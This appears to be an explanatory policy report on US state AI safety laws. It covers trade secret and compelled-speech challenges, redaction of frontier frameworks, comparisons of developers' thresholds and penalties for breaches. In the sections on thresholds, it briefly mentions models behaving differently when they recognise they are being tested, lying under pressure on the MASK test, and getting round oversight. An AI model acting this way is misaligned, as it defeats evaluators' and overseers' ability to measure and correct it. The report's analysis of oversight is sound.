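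## How have courts and older disclosure regimes treated trade secrets?

American companies have two main constitutional objections to laws that force them to publish information. They can argue that the state is taking their trade secrets without paying for them, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and that it is forcing them to speak, in violation of the First. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid most of the trade secret objection by letting developers redact their real trade secrets. Redaction does little to resolve the forced speech objection, which a federal appeals court is now considering in a case about another California AI law.

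Some companies seem to use their right to redact information from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to hide bad news.

### When does publishing a secret take property?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets that state law recognises as property.

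Monsanto made pesticides, and federal law required it to register each one with the Environmental Protection Agency before selling it. The applications included the pesticide's formula and data on its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto sued after Congress allowed the agency to publish that data. The Supreme Court divided the claim into three periods, which the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) sets out:

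- **Before 1972**, the statute was silent on whether the agency could publish the data. Publication was not a taking, because nobody had promised Monsanto secrecy and the government had long regulated the industry.
- **From 1972 to 1978**, companies could mark information as a trade secret, and the statute barred the agency from disclosing it. Publishing data from these years could be a taking, because it would break an explicit promise.
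- **After 1978**, the statute allowed the agency to publish all health, safety and environmental data, trade secret or not. Publication was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in return for the right to sell.

The outcome therefore depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. Even for the middle period, the Court did not block the law, because Monsanto could sue the government for compensation.

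Cigarette makers won in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients in descending order of weight. The state could publish the lists if it concluded that doing so could reduce risks to public health. The companies had spent heavily on keeping their recipes secret, and federal law also required ingredient lists but kept them confidential. A divided First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Massachusetts and some neighbouring states, held that the Massachusetts law was an unconstitutional taking.

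One difference between *Monsanto* and *Philip Morris* is what the companies got in return for their information. Monsanto got a registration, and with it a period in which competitors could not rely on some of its data. The lead opinion in *Philip Morris* found no comparable benefit from Massachusetts, which was only letting companies go on selling products they already sold there. Notice alone cannot explain why the cases came out differently, because the tobacco companies also knew the terms before they submitted anything.

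The two laws also differed in what the government could publish. The pesticide statute let the agency publish safety data but exempted secrets such as manufacturing processes. The Massachusetts law let the state publish the recipe, which would have destroyed most of the recipe's value, and required the state to find only that publication "could" help public health.

Courts still disagree about whether permission to sell a product is enough of a benefit for the government to demand a company's property in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court said that selling produce across state lines was not a special benefit of that kind. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products.

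The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California, took the broader view of *Monsanto* in *Stolfi*. Oregon requires drug makers to explain large price rises and report their costs and profits. The state posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, argued that every use of that exception would be a taking. All three judges rejected the claim. The court reasoned that companies in a heavily regulated industry should expect such rules, and that a company could stop selling in Oregon if it valued its secrets more than its sales there.

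That reasoning is harsh on a company whose secrets took years to develop. But PhRMA had challenged every possible application of the exception, and such a challenge is very hard to win. The decision leaves room for a company to sue over the release of a particular secret.

### What the takings cases mean for AI frameworks

SB 53 gives a developer much weaker grounds for a takings claim than any of these laws. The developer may redact trade secrets from its framework where necessary, so the state does not take them, and it has no property in passages that are not trade secrets. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a commentary for the legal think tank LawAI, Sokhansanj (2026) calls such redaction rights a "safety valve" that reduces exposure to takings claims.

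A dispute could still arise over whether a redaction was "necessary". If the Attorney General ordered a company to publish a redacted passage and the company thought this would destroy a real trade secret, it could raise the Fifth Amendment. The court would probably settle the case by interpreting SB 53, without ruling on the constitutional question.

The cases matter more for future legislation. If California repealed the trade secret ground for redaction, *Stolfi* would help the state defend the change, at least for frameworks written after the repeal. A developer could answer that AI has no history of regulation like that of pesticides or medicines. It could also argue that its models are ordinary goods, like raisins, rather than dangerous products, like pesticides, but that would be harder to argue if its own framework describes how a model might help someone build a weapon. New York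 and Illinois are in other circuits, where neither *Stolfi* nor *Philip Morris* is binding.

A state could also require developers to show the Attorney General the full framework in confidence. That would be much easier to defend than a duty to publish it, because the decisions in *Monsanto* and *Philip Morris* both depended on the harm from letting competitors see a secret. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included such a requirement.

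### When may a state make a company speak?

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. How hard a state's disclosure law is to defend depends mostly on the kind of speech a court thinks it compels.

| Level of review | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* test | Factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome |
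| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this, reasoning that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding facts about the terms of his services. *Zauderer* concerned misleading advertising, but lower courts have applied the test to disclosures that serve other purposes, such as health warnings.

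In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), X Corp. challenged AB 587, a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they moderated content. Companies had to say whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit decided that the test did not apply to this requirement because the reports went beyond facts about a product. A company had to take a position on politically contested questions, in categories the state had chosen. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional.

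A frontier developer could make a similar argument against SB 53, because the state has defined "catastrophic risk" and a company must explain how it manages that risk even if it thinks the risk isn't real. Another 2024 decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, may help the developer more. In that case, the Ninth Circuit objected to a California law that made online businesses assess and report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content.

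California can reply that the companies in both 2024 cases had to give opinions about other people's speech, while a framework mostly covers a company's own engineering and management, such as who can copy a model's weights and what happens after a failed test. The company also chooses its own thresholds and may state that it considers the risk low. This seems to me the better reading of the precedents, but some items, such as a judgement about whether a safeguard is adequate, are harder to classify as plain fact.

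The Ninth Circuit was friendlier to disclosure in *Stolfi*, where PhRMA also raised a speech claim. Two of the three judges treated the price reports as commercial speech, even though the companies had to explain why they raised prices. They upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether the easier *Zauderer* test applied. Oregon did not have to prove that its law lowered prices. The majority called it "common sense" that publishing price and cost information would help buyers negotiate. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on this claim. He accepted that the state could demand figures such as prices and revenue, but not an account of a company's pricing strategy.

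*Stolfi* helps California less than it might seem. The majority stressed that Oregon's reports concerned particular drugs on the market. A framework covers a company's models in general, including some it never sells. A transparency report on a newly released model is closer to the drug reports. The majority also counted Oregon's posting of the information itself in the state's favour, but SB 53 makes the developer publish on its own website. California could remove that second difference by collecting and posting the frameworks itself.

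Redaction does not answer the speech objection. A developer that may black out its trade secrets must still write and publish everything else.

The Supreme Court may revisit these questions. PhRMA (2026) has asked it to decide whether a reporting law passes intermediate scrutiny merely because it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product, and whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret. On 22 June 2026, the justices asked the federal government for its views (Scherer, 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*). Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists the petition as pending (*Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*).

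### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first major test of these arguments in AI concerns a different California statute, AB 2013. It requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering 12 topics such as the sources of the data, its approximate size and whether it includes copyrighted material. The duty began on 1 January 2026 and applies to systems released since the start of 2022. LawAI points out that AB 2013, unlike SB 53, has no exception for trade secrets.

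xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague. In its view, even a partial list of sources could show competitors what data to collect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. California answers that the law asks only for general descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a single trade secret it would have to reveal.

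On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI's main problem was a lack of detail. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026) reports that Bernal wrote that the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it hard to find that it was likely to win. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he also saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but an injunction requires a likelihood of success.

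xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. By 28 November, Popular AI reports, the court had not published a decision. Bernal has paused the case in his own court, and developers must still publish their summaries. No court has yet made a final ruling on whether AB 2013 takes anyone's trade secrets.

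The takings claim has some force because AB 2013 covers models that companies built before the law existed. A company that chose its data in 2022 could not have known that California would later require disclosures about it. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published quite general summaries. Sokhansanj argues that if the Attorney General accepts summaries like these, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would force it to give up anything its competitors have not. xAI has also published a summary, which names broad groups of sources such as public internet data.

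xAI's speech claim matters more for frontier frameworks than its trade secret claim. If xAI won only on trade secrets, California could cite SB 53's redaction clause to argue that the ruling did not affect that law. A broad ruling that AI disclosures deserve strict scrutiny would immediately endanger SB 53. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* extends this concern to New York and Illinois. Courts there would not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but any developer that sued there would certainly cite its ruling.

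The court could also rule narrowly, because it is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief. It could agree with Bernal that the company's evidence was too weak. Even if the court kept intermediate scrutiny, developers would have more grounds to sue than under the *Zauderer* test, which California and its supporters want.

### What firms do when they may redact

Redaction has a much longer history in securities law. American public companies must file their important contracts with the SEC, which publishes them. For example, a small drug company might have to file the licence agreement it signed with a larger partner, but it can black out the royalty rate so that other potential partners do not learn what it accepted.

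Before 2019, a company needed the SEC's approval to redact a contract it filed publicly. It filed the redacted version and sent the agency the full text, with the sensitive passages marked and a legal argument for withholding them. SEC staff could refuse the request or tell the company to redact less. Approval expired on a set date, and the company had to apply again to keep the passages secret after that.

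In April 2019, the SEC stopped requiring companies to get approval for redactions in most cases. A company now decides what to redact, marks each gap with brackets and states on the first page that it has left information out. At first, the information had to be both immaterial and likely to cause competitive harm if published. The SEC later replaced the second requirement with an easier one, that the company treats that type of information as private or confidential. SEC staff can still ask for the full text and the company's reasons for redacting it.

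Under SB 53, as under the SEC's newer system, the company decides what to redact and nobody approves it in advance. SB 53 has a stricter test of what counts as secret, but it lacks two of the SEC's protections. Securities law requires the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, while California has no routine review of frameworks. The SEC also forbids companies to redact material information, however sensitive, and SB 53 has no such limit.

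In *Redacted Disclosure* (2006), Robert Verrecchia and Joseph Weber studied companies that redacted their contracts under the older system. They found that these companies' shares were more expensive to trade because the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell them was wider. A wider gap usually means that traders fear someone else knows more than they do.

*Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, Floros and Johnson, 2016) examined companies selling shares to the public for the first time and found that nearly 40% had redacted something from their filings. Compared with companies that redacted nothing, they sold their shares at a larger discount to the price the market soon put on them. If a company sells ten million shares at $20 and they close at $23 on the first day, it has given up $30 million it might have raised. A company that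 accepts a larger loss of this kind presumably has something worth hiding, so these results fit the view that many redactions protect real commercial secrets.

Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su studied redaction requests in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (2022). They measured how much more heavily investors bet against a company's shares than its known characteristics would predict, and treated the excess as a sign of bad news that managers had not disclosed. Companies with more of these unexplained bets were more likely to ask the SEC for permission to redact material contracts. The link was stronger where the risk of lawsuits was low and outside monitoring was weak. Redacting companies with heavy unexplained bets also later performed worse and were more prone to sudden falls in their share price. These findings suggest that some companies redact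 to hide bad news, but they don't show that every redaction has that purpose.

This evidence is indirect, since short sellers can be wrong and a struggling company may also have real secrets. But the pattern is worrying for SB 53 because it appeared even though SEC staff could read the full text of every request. A developer that decides alone what to redact has more freedom to hide an embarrassing passage.

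Investors' reactions are also a weaker check on AI developers. A company's share price may fall at once when it redacts a contract, but a large technology company's share price probably won't fall when it redacts its safety framework, because the framework has little to do with next year's profits.

Oregon's drug-price law shows how readily companies claim secrecy when they have little to lose by doing so. By May 2020, drug makers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. PhRMA put the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023. The state had not released any of the information, although its lawyer conceded that a lawsuit might have influenced this. These counts don't show how many claims were valid, and the public can't find out unless someone tests them.

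Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that regulators should not accept trade secrecy claims without scrutiny, because a company can use secrecy to protect itself from criticism as well as from competitors. They recommend giving different audiences different amounts of information, an approach the EU Code already takes. A competitor who reads a secret training method can copy it, while a regulator who reads it in confidence can check whether the company's tests were any good.

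## How specific are the frameworks that developers have published?

Even when a developer has redacted nothing, readers of its framework usually cannot tell when the company must add a safeguard or hold back a model. Most developers name the risks that concern them and describe how they test for those risks, but they are much less precise about which results would make them act and who would decide.

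### Which frameworks are public

Anthropic was the first major company to publish a framework for California's SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI (2025) completed its own on 30 December, two days before the duty to publish began. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the duty began, although its voluntary Preparedness Framework had been public throughout.

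Google and Meta probably rely on their main frameworks to comply with California's SB 53, since neither appears to keep a separate legal document. SB 53 allows this because it requires a framework on the ten topics, but not a new one. The grading sheets in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) list only one framework for Google. For Meta, they list a new framework from April 2026 and an older policy that it seems to replace. Microsoft and Amazon may also rely on their main frameworks, since METR listed a single framework for each in December 2025.

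| Developer | Framework | Date | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025, updated March 2026 | Legal document alongside a voluntary policy |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | December 2025, new version June 2026 | Legal document |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Legal document alongside a voluntary policy |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | April 2026 | Probably both |
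| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | April 2026 | Probably both |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Public by December 2025 | Company policy, possibly both |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Public by December 2025 | Company policy, possibly both |

The titles are little help in identifying which document a company relies on to meet its legal duty. Microsoft's company policy and OpenAI's legal document have the same name, and California has no register that lists each company's document.

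As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no published framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Mistral has signed the EU Code, which requires publication only where necessary. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, the AI Office should have an unpublished framework from the company.

### Why some developers keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary policy alongside their legal document so that it can go beyond what the law requires.

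The frameworks that developers publish to comply with the law cover smaller disasters than their voluntary ones. OpenAI's statutory framework gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage as an example of severe harm, while its Preparedness Framework sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's two documents differ in the same way, since its voluntary policy uses the term "catastrophic risk" only for extremes such as threats to human existence.

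OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, is also broader in that it does not depend on the legal compute thresholds. If OpenAI trained a small model with less compute than those thresholds and found that it was very good at designing toxins, probably only the Preparedness Framework would apply.

Anthropic's legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers some risks that its voluntary policy leaves out, such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The thresholds in the voluntary policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

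Internal use is one of SB 53's ten topics, but neither company's legal document fully covers models that the company uses only internally. OpenAI's document applies to internal use "in some cases", where a model might get round oversight. The institute's grading sheets quote Anthropic as saying that some internal uses come under separate processes that were still "in development" in March 2026.

Keeping two documents also limits a company's legal exposure, because SB 53 requires it to follow its statutory framework but not every safety policy it publishes. In December 2025, Anthropic argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew. That protection does not cover the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose central promise Anthropic rewrote two months later. METR's *Published company policies* lists four more versions since then.

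### How OpenAI organised its legal framework

About half of OpenAI's 20-page framework concerns how the company identifies, measures and reduces risk. Shorter chapters cover security, reports on individual models, outside experts, the division of responsibility, and changes to the framework.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests that it can repeat at scale. It has decided in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a new risk tier. Some tests can help rule a tier out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. OpenAI therefore also considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment".

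Some of the commitments are definite. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless added safeguards reduce the risk enough. Every six months it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. When it makes a material change to the framework, it publishes the change and the reasons in a changelog within 30 days.

Other passages commit OpenAI to very little. For example, it "may solicit" the views of outside experts. The word "appropriate" appears more than a dozen times, often in place of details about what the company will do. SB 53, unlike the EU Code, does not define the word, so the same sentences commit the company to less in California.

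OpenAI also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs releases. If OpenAI departed from the appendix, a court might have to decide whether that reference had made the appendix part of the statutory framework.

### The SaferAI study

The most detailed assessment so far mainly covers the older, voluntary policies. In it, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. Each score comes with supporting quotations, an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

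The criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Under them, a company first states what probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then chooses a measurable warning sign and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once that sign appears. For example, a company might decide that once a model solves half of a set of expert hacking challenges, its filters must stop 99% of testers' attempts to misuse it. If the filters stopped only 95%, the company would pause until they improved.

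No company came close to this standard. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion. Suppose two companies are graded on two equally weighted criteria. One scores 80% and 0%, and the other scores 0% and 60%. Their totals are 40% and 30%, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would total 70%. The ceiling for the real companies was 54%, three times the median score.

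| Dimension | What a framework should cover | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and how each could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks the decision, and what the company discloses | 20% | 75% |

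The highest scores for risk analysis are lower than those in any other area, so companies have few good examples to copy. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable conditions. Most also scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks.

Governance has the largest gap between the median score and the ceiling. Only Anthropic described in detail something like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A company could fix much of this without advances in AI research, because other industries have had risk officers and auditors for decades.

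The study found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pauses in development. A company that writes that it "may consider" a pause when its safeguards fail can keep its word without pausing. Many frameworks also leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto, and companies often promise to develop a safeguard later instead of describing it in advance. Stelling and colleagues accept that this discretion may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty, but conclude that the frameworks are better at helping companies improve their own practice than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

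They also acknowledge several limits. The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. The scores record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and different assessors might have scored the same passage differently. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a company is safe, while a low score is better evidence that it has made few commitments that outsiders could hold it to.

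The percentages also don't measure legal compliance. SB 53 does not require a company to state how much risk it will accept or to have an internal auditor, so a framework could comply with the law and still score poorly. Most of the statutory frameworks also came out too late to be included in the study.

### Newer grades from the Future of Life Institute

The 2026 index is more recent, but only partly covers the statutory frameworks. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

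| Company | Grade for its framework | Documents in the grading sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) and Responsible Scaling Policy (April 2026) |
| OpenAI | C+ | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | C | Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) |
| Meta | C- | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) and its older policy (July 2025) |
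| xAI | D | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) |

The grades for OpenAI and xAI therefore do not cover their statutory frameworks. OpenAI published its framework only six days before the cutoff, which may explain its omission, but xAI's had been public for five months.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, Anthropic's grade for its frameworks rose from C+, while Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D+ to D. Changes this small may mean little, since the panel gained a new member between the two editions. A framework can become more detailed while demanding less of the company. Anthropic's grade rose even though reviewers strongly criticised it for weakening its promise to pause, and they found its definitions, thresholds and risk tiers the most detailed of any company's.

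Like SaferAI, the panel criticised the lack of measurable thresholds. The two assessments are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators for this area and drew on the evidence SaferAI had collected.

### Comparing four thresholds for cyberattacks

Most leading developers set some kind of threshold for a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. The descriptions of Anthropic's and Google's thresholds below come from the Future of Life Institute.

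| Developer | Threshold | What must follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two tiers: meaningful help with attacks, and fully autonomous operations | An argument that the risk is acceptable | A Responsible Scaling Officer has this role under the voluntary policy |
| Google | One critical level, based on how much the model helps attackers | A set level of security and a safety case | Unclear which body can stop a release without executives' agreement |
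| OpenAI | Three tiers, from help with known methods to new attacks on well-defended targets | No deployment unless the remaining risk is acceptable | A "holistic judgment", with advice from a Safety Advisory Group |
| xAI | None stated | No deployment unless the risk is acceptable | An "overall judgment" by the company |

Suppose an independent laboratory tests a new model on ten reasonably well-defended company networks, and the model breaks into six of them without human help.

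A model reaches OpenAI's second tier if it can give substantial help to small organisations. One way to do so is to automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, so the laboratory would have good evidence that the model had reached this tier. The third tier includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. The model might also fit that description if its methods were original enough.

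If the model had broken into only one network, the laboratory could not say whether the model had reached even the second tier. OpenAI has scores that would help determine this, but its framework does not include them.

Even with a clear result, the laboratory would not know which safeguards OpenAI must add, because the statutory framework describes safeguards in general terms and does not assign any to particular tiers. The voluntary Preparedness Framework is clearer because it ties safeguards to its "High" and "Critical" levels, including a halt to development at "Critical".

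The same result would point towards Anthropic's upper tier, because the model acted alone. Anthropic would then need a safety argument, which outsiders could judge only if the company published it. The voluntary policy has the advantage of naming an officer, but it sets no threshold for cyberattacks.

Google's threshold would be harder for the laboratory to assess, because measuring how much a model helps attackers would require comparing people who had the model with similar people who did not. The institute's panel found that no company had run such a human trial on the flagship models it graded. Google is more specific about the consequences. It links its cyber threshold to a level on RAND's security scale, and it also calls for a safety case when a model crosses the threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

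An outside laboratory would also have trouble testing a model against the thresholds in any of these documents. The thresholds concern what a model could do without its safeguards, but the public usually gets a version trained to refuse. If that version refuses to attack a network, the laboratory cannot tell whether the model could do it.

xAI's framework gives an outsider almost nothing to check. xAI (2026) acknowledges that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help, and treats cyberattacks as a core risk. But it measures the risk with "a set of benchmarks" that it does not name, and gives no score at which it would act. The December 2025 version had at least named two public tests of hacking ability, including Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges.

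Two sentences on how xAI weighs the remaining risk are identical to sentences in OpenAI's framework, which came out a month earlier. In one of them, both companies promise to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's framework includes such tiers for three of its four categories. xAI's chapters on risk define none, so in the version Californians can read, xAI promises to review tiers that the document does not contain. xAI may have defined them in a fuller version for the AI Office.

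### A number does not always help

xAI used to be the clearest exception to the general wording. In its first statutory framework, xAI set two numerical limits. A model could answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie in fewer than half of the cases in a test called MASK. The chapters on risk in the June 2026 version contain neither number.

The first limit was precise enough to give a clear pass or fail. If the test had 200 restricted questions, a model that answered nine would pass and one that answered ten would fail. But xAI used internal questions, so nobody outside the company could repeat the test.

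The second limit used MASK, a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. Anyone with access to a model could therefore check xAI's claim, but the limit was so lax that a model could lie in 499 cases out of 1,000 and still pass.

Meta's cyber threshold is another example. The institute's grading sheets describe it as a score on a set of simple hacking challenges. Models that score below it count as "moderate or lower" risk, while the rest go on to a harder set. Meta's staff can apply a score more consistently than a phrase such as "meaningful help". But one reviewer complained that the company does not disclose its thresholds, and an outsider needs both the challenges and the threshold score to repeat the assessment.

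### The developers' case for general wording

Developers have reasons to avoid fixed numbers. In its policy, which METR quotes, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they "offer important flexibility" while understanding of frontier risks is still developing. Anthropic made a similar argument when it called for a federal law that would make safety practices public without locking in technical methods that may soon be outdated.

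Tests go out of date quickly. For example, if a company promised extra safeguards for any model that solved half of a public set of hacking challenges, and the answers then leaked into training data, the company would have to add safeguards to harmless models or rewrite its framework.

A low score can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats its test results as a minimum, because someone may later find a better way to bring out a model's abilities. In its 2025 framework, xAI warned that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. A company that relied only on a fixed score could therefore release a dangerous model while complying with its own framework.

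These are good arguments against deciding by a single number, but much weaker ones against publishing the numbers a company already uses. OpenAI could keep its test questions secret but publish its current scores, explain that they are only part of the evidence, and change them when they stop being useful, as SB 53 allows.

Another reason for general wording, unrelated to the immaturity of the science, is that a precise promise creates legal risk. Immature science also does not explain why a framework cannot name the person who can stop a release.

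## What are the penalties for breaking a published framework?

A large frontier developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York, starting in January 2027, it can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but it applies to breaches of the AI Act, not of the framework itself.

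### How a company policy becomes a legal duty

Before 2026, no statute required a developer to follow its own safety policy. A developer that ignored its policy mainly risked criticism, though someone might have accused it of deceiving customers. California law now requires a large developer to "comply with" the framework it writes and publishes, and New York's RAISE Act contains the same wording.

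Each developer therefore sets some of its own legal duties. Suppose one company's framework requires a safety committee to review test results at least seven days before any release, while a rival's framework sets no minimum period. Both committees review the results three days before a release. Only the first company has broken the law, even if its model is safer. The Attorney General does not have to show that anyone was harmed or that seven days was a sensible period.

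### Four breaches and one defence

California and New York penalise the same four breaches by large developers, but only one of them has a good-faith defence.

| Breach | Example | Good-faith defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish or send a compliant document | A framework omits one of the ten topics | No |
| Making a materially false or misleading statement | A company claims an outside test that never took place | Yes |
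| Failing to report a critical safety incident as required | A company reports an incident a month late | No |
| Failing to follow the framework | A company skips a test it promised to run | No |

The defence covers a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company promises in its framework to log every copy of its model weights, but a software fault disables the log for three months. During that time, the company releases a model and reports that it has followed its framework. The defence would probably cover the report if the company's routine checks had shown no problem. If engineers had sent warnings that managers never opened, the managers may have been sincere, but the report would be hard to call reasonable.

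In both cases the company still failed to keep the log. The defence applies only to the rules on statements, and neither law excuses an honest failure to follow the framework. Good faith might still reduce the penalty, which depends on the "severity" of the violation. Neither law sets out how to measure severity, so a court would have to decide whether a deliberate but harmless breach is worse than an accidental one that caused harm.

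California's penalty clause also leaves out some of SB 53's duties. A developer must keep the unredacted text of its framework for five years, but the clause does not mention failing to do so. It does not mention skipping the annual review either, although a developer that had promised the review in its framework would be failing to follow that framework.

The Attorney General may be able to fill these gaps with older laws, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. For example, California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice. Such an order could matter more than a fine, because SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines and doesn't let anyone halt a release.

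New York's law expressly creates no right for private parties to sue. Under California's law, only the Attorney General can seek the penalties, but the law does not rule out private suits under other laws. A customer who lost money because a developer broke a safety promise might try to bring such a suit, though few customers could trace a loss to a skipped test.

### How might a court count violations?

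Neither state defines a "violation", and the total penalty could depend heavily on how a court counts violations. Suppose a company promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model before release. It then releases four models without the test and falsely states in each model's transparency report that the test took place. Each model has been on sale for 90 days when the Attorney General sues.

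| What counts as a violation | Number | California maximum | New York maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broken promise as a whole | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each untested release | 4 | $4 million | $10 million |
| Each untested release and each false report | 8 | $8 million | $22 million |
| Each day that each untested model is on sale | 360 | $360 million | $1.08 billion |

The third method seems the most natural, because the developer breaks its promise again with each release and both laws list a false statement as a separate breach. California's Attorney General could also cite a clause requiring courts to interpret SB 53 liberally, in line with its purposes. A developer would answer that courts usually read penalty clauses narrowly.

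Counting each day as a separate violation is harder to defend. The New York State Senate wrote a daily penalty into another part of the RAISE Act, under which a developer can owe $1,000 for each day that it fails to file its disclosure statement. The state office that administers the Act imposes that penalty itself, after a hearing. The legislators evidently knew how to write a daily penalty, but they did not write one for breaches of a framework. A federal bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner is also explicit, with penalties of up to $250,000 "per violation, per day", according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

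The New York figures also depend on reading "subsequent" as "later in time." A developer could argue that a violation is subsequent only if a court has already found an earlier one. On that reading, penalties for the four untested releases would total at most $4 million in a first lawsuit.

These sums are small for the companies that would pay them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so it took in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, roughly every 90 seconds. Even a company that had just reached the $500 million revenue threshold would take in $1 million in less than a day.

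A fine of this size may not deter a company, especially one that stands to gain a lot by releasing a model early. If a new model brought in $5 million a day, releasing it a week early would earn $35 million, far more than the penalty for skipping one test. A lawsuit could still hurt the company in other ways, since the state could demand internal documents and anyone later harmed by the model could use the court's findings.

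### Employees as a source of evidence

Unlike a missing document, a skipped test is rarely visible to outsiders, so the Attorney General will often need someone inside the company to report it.

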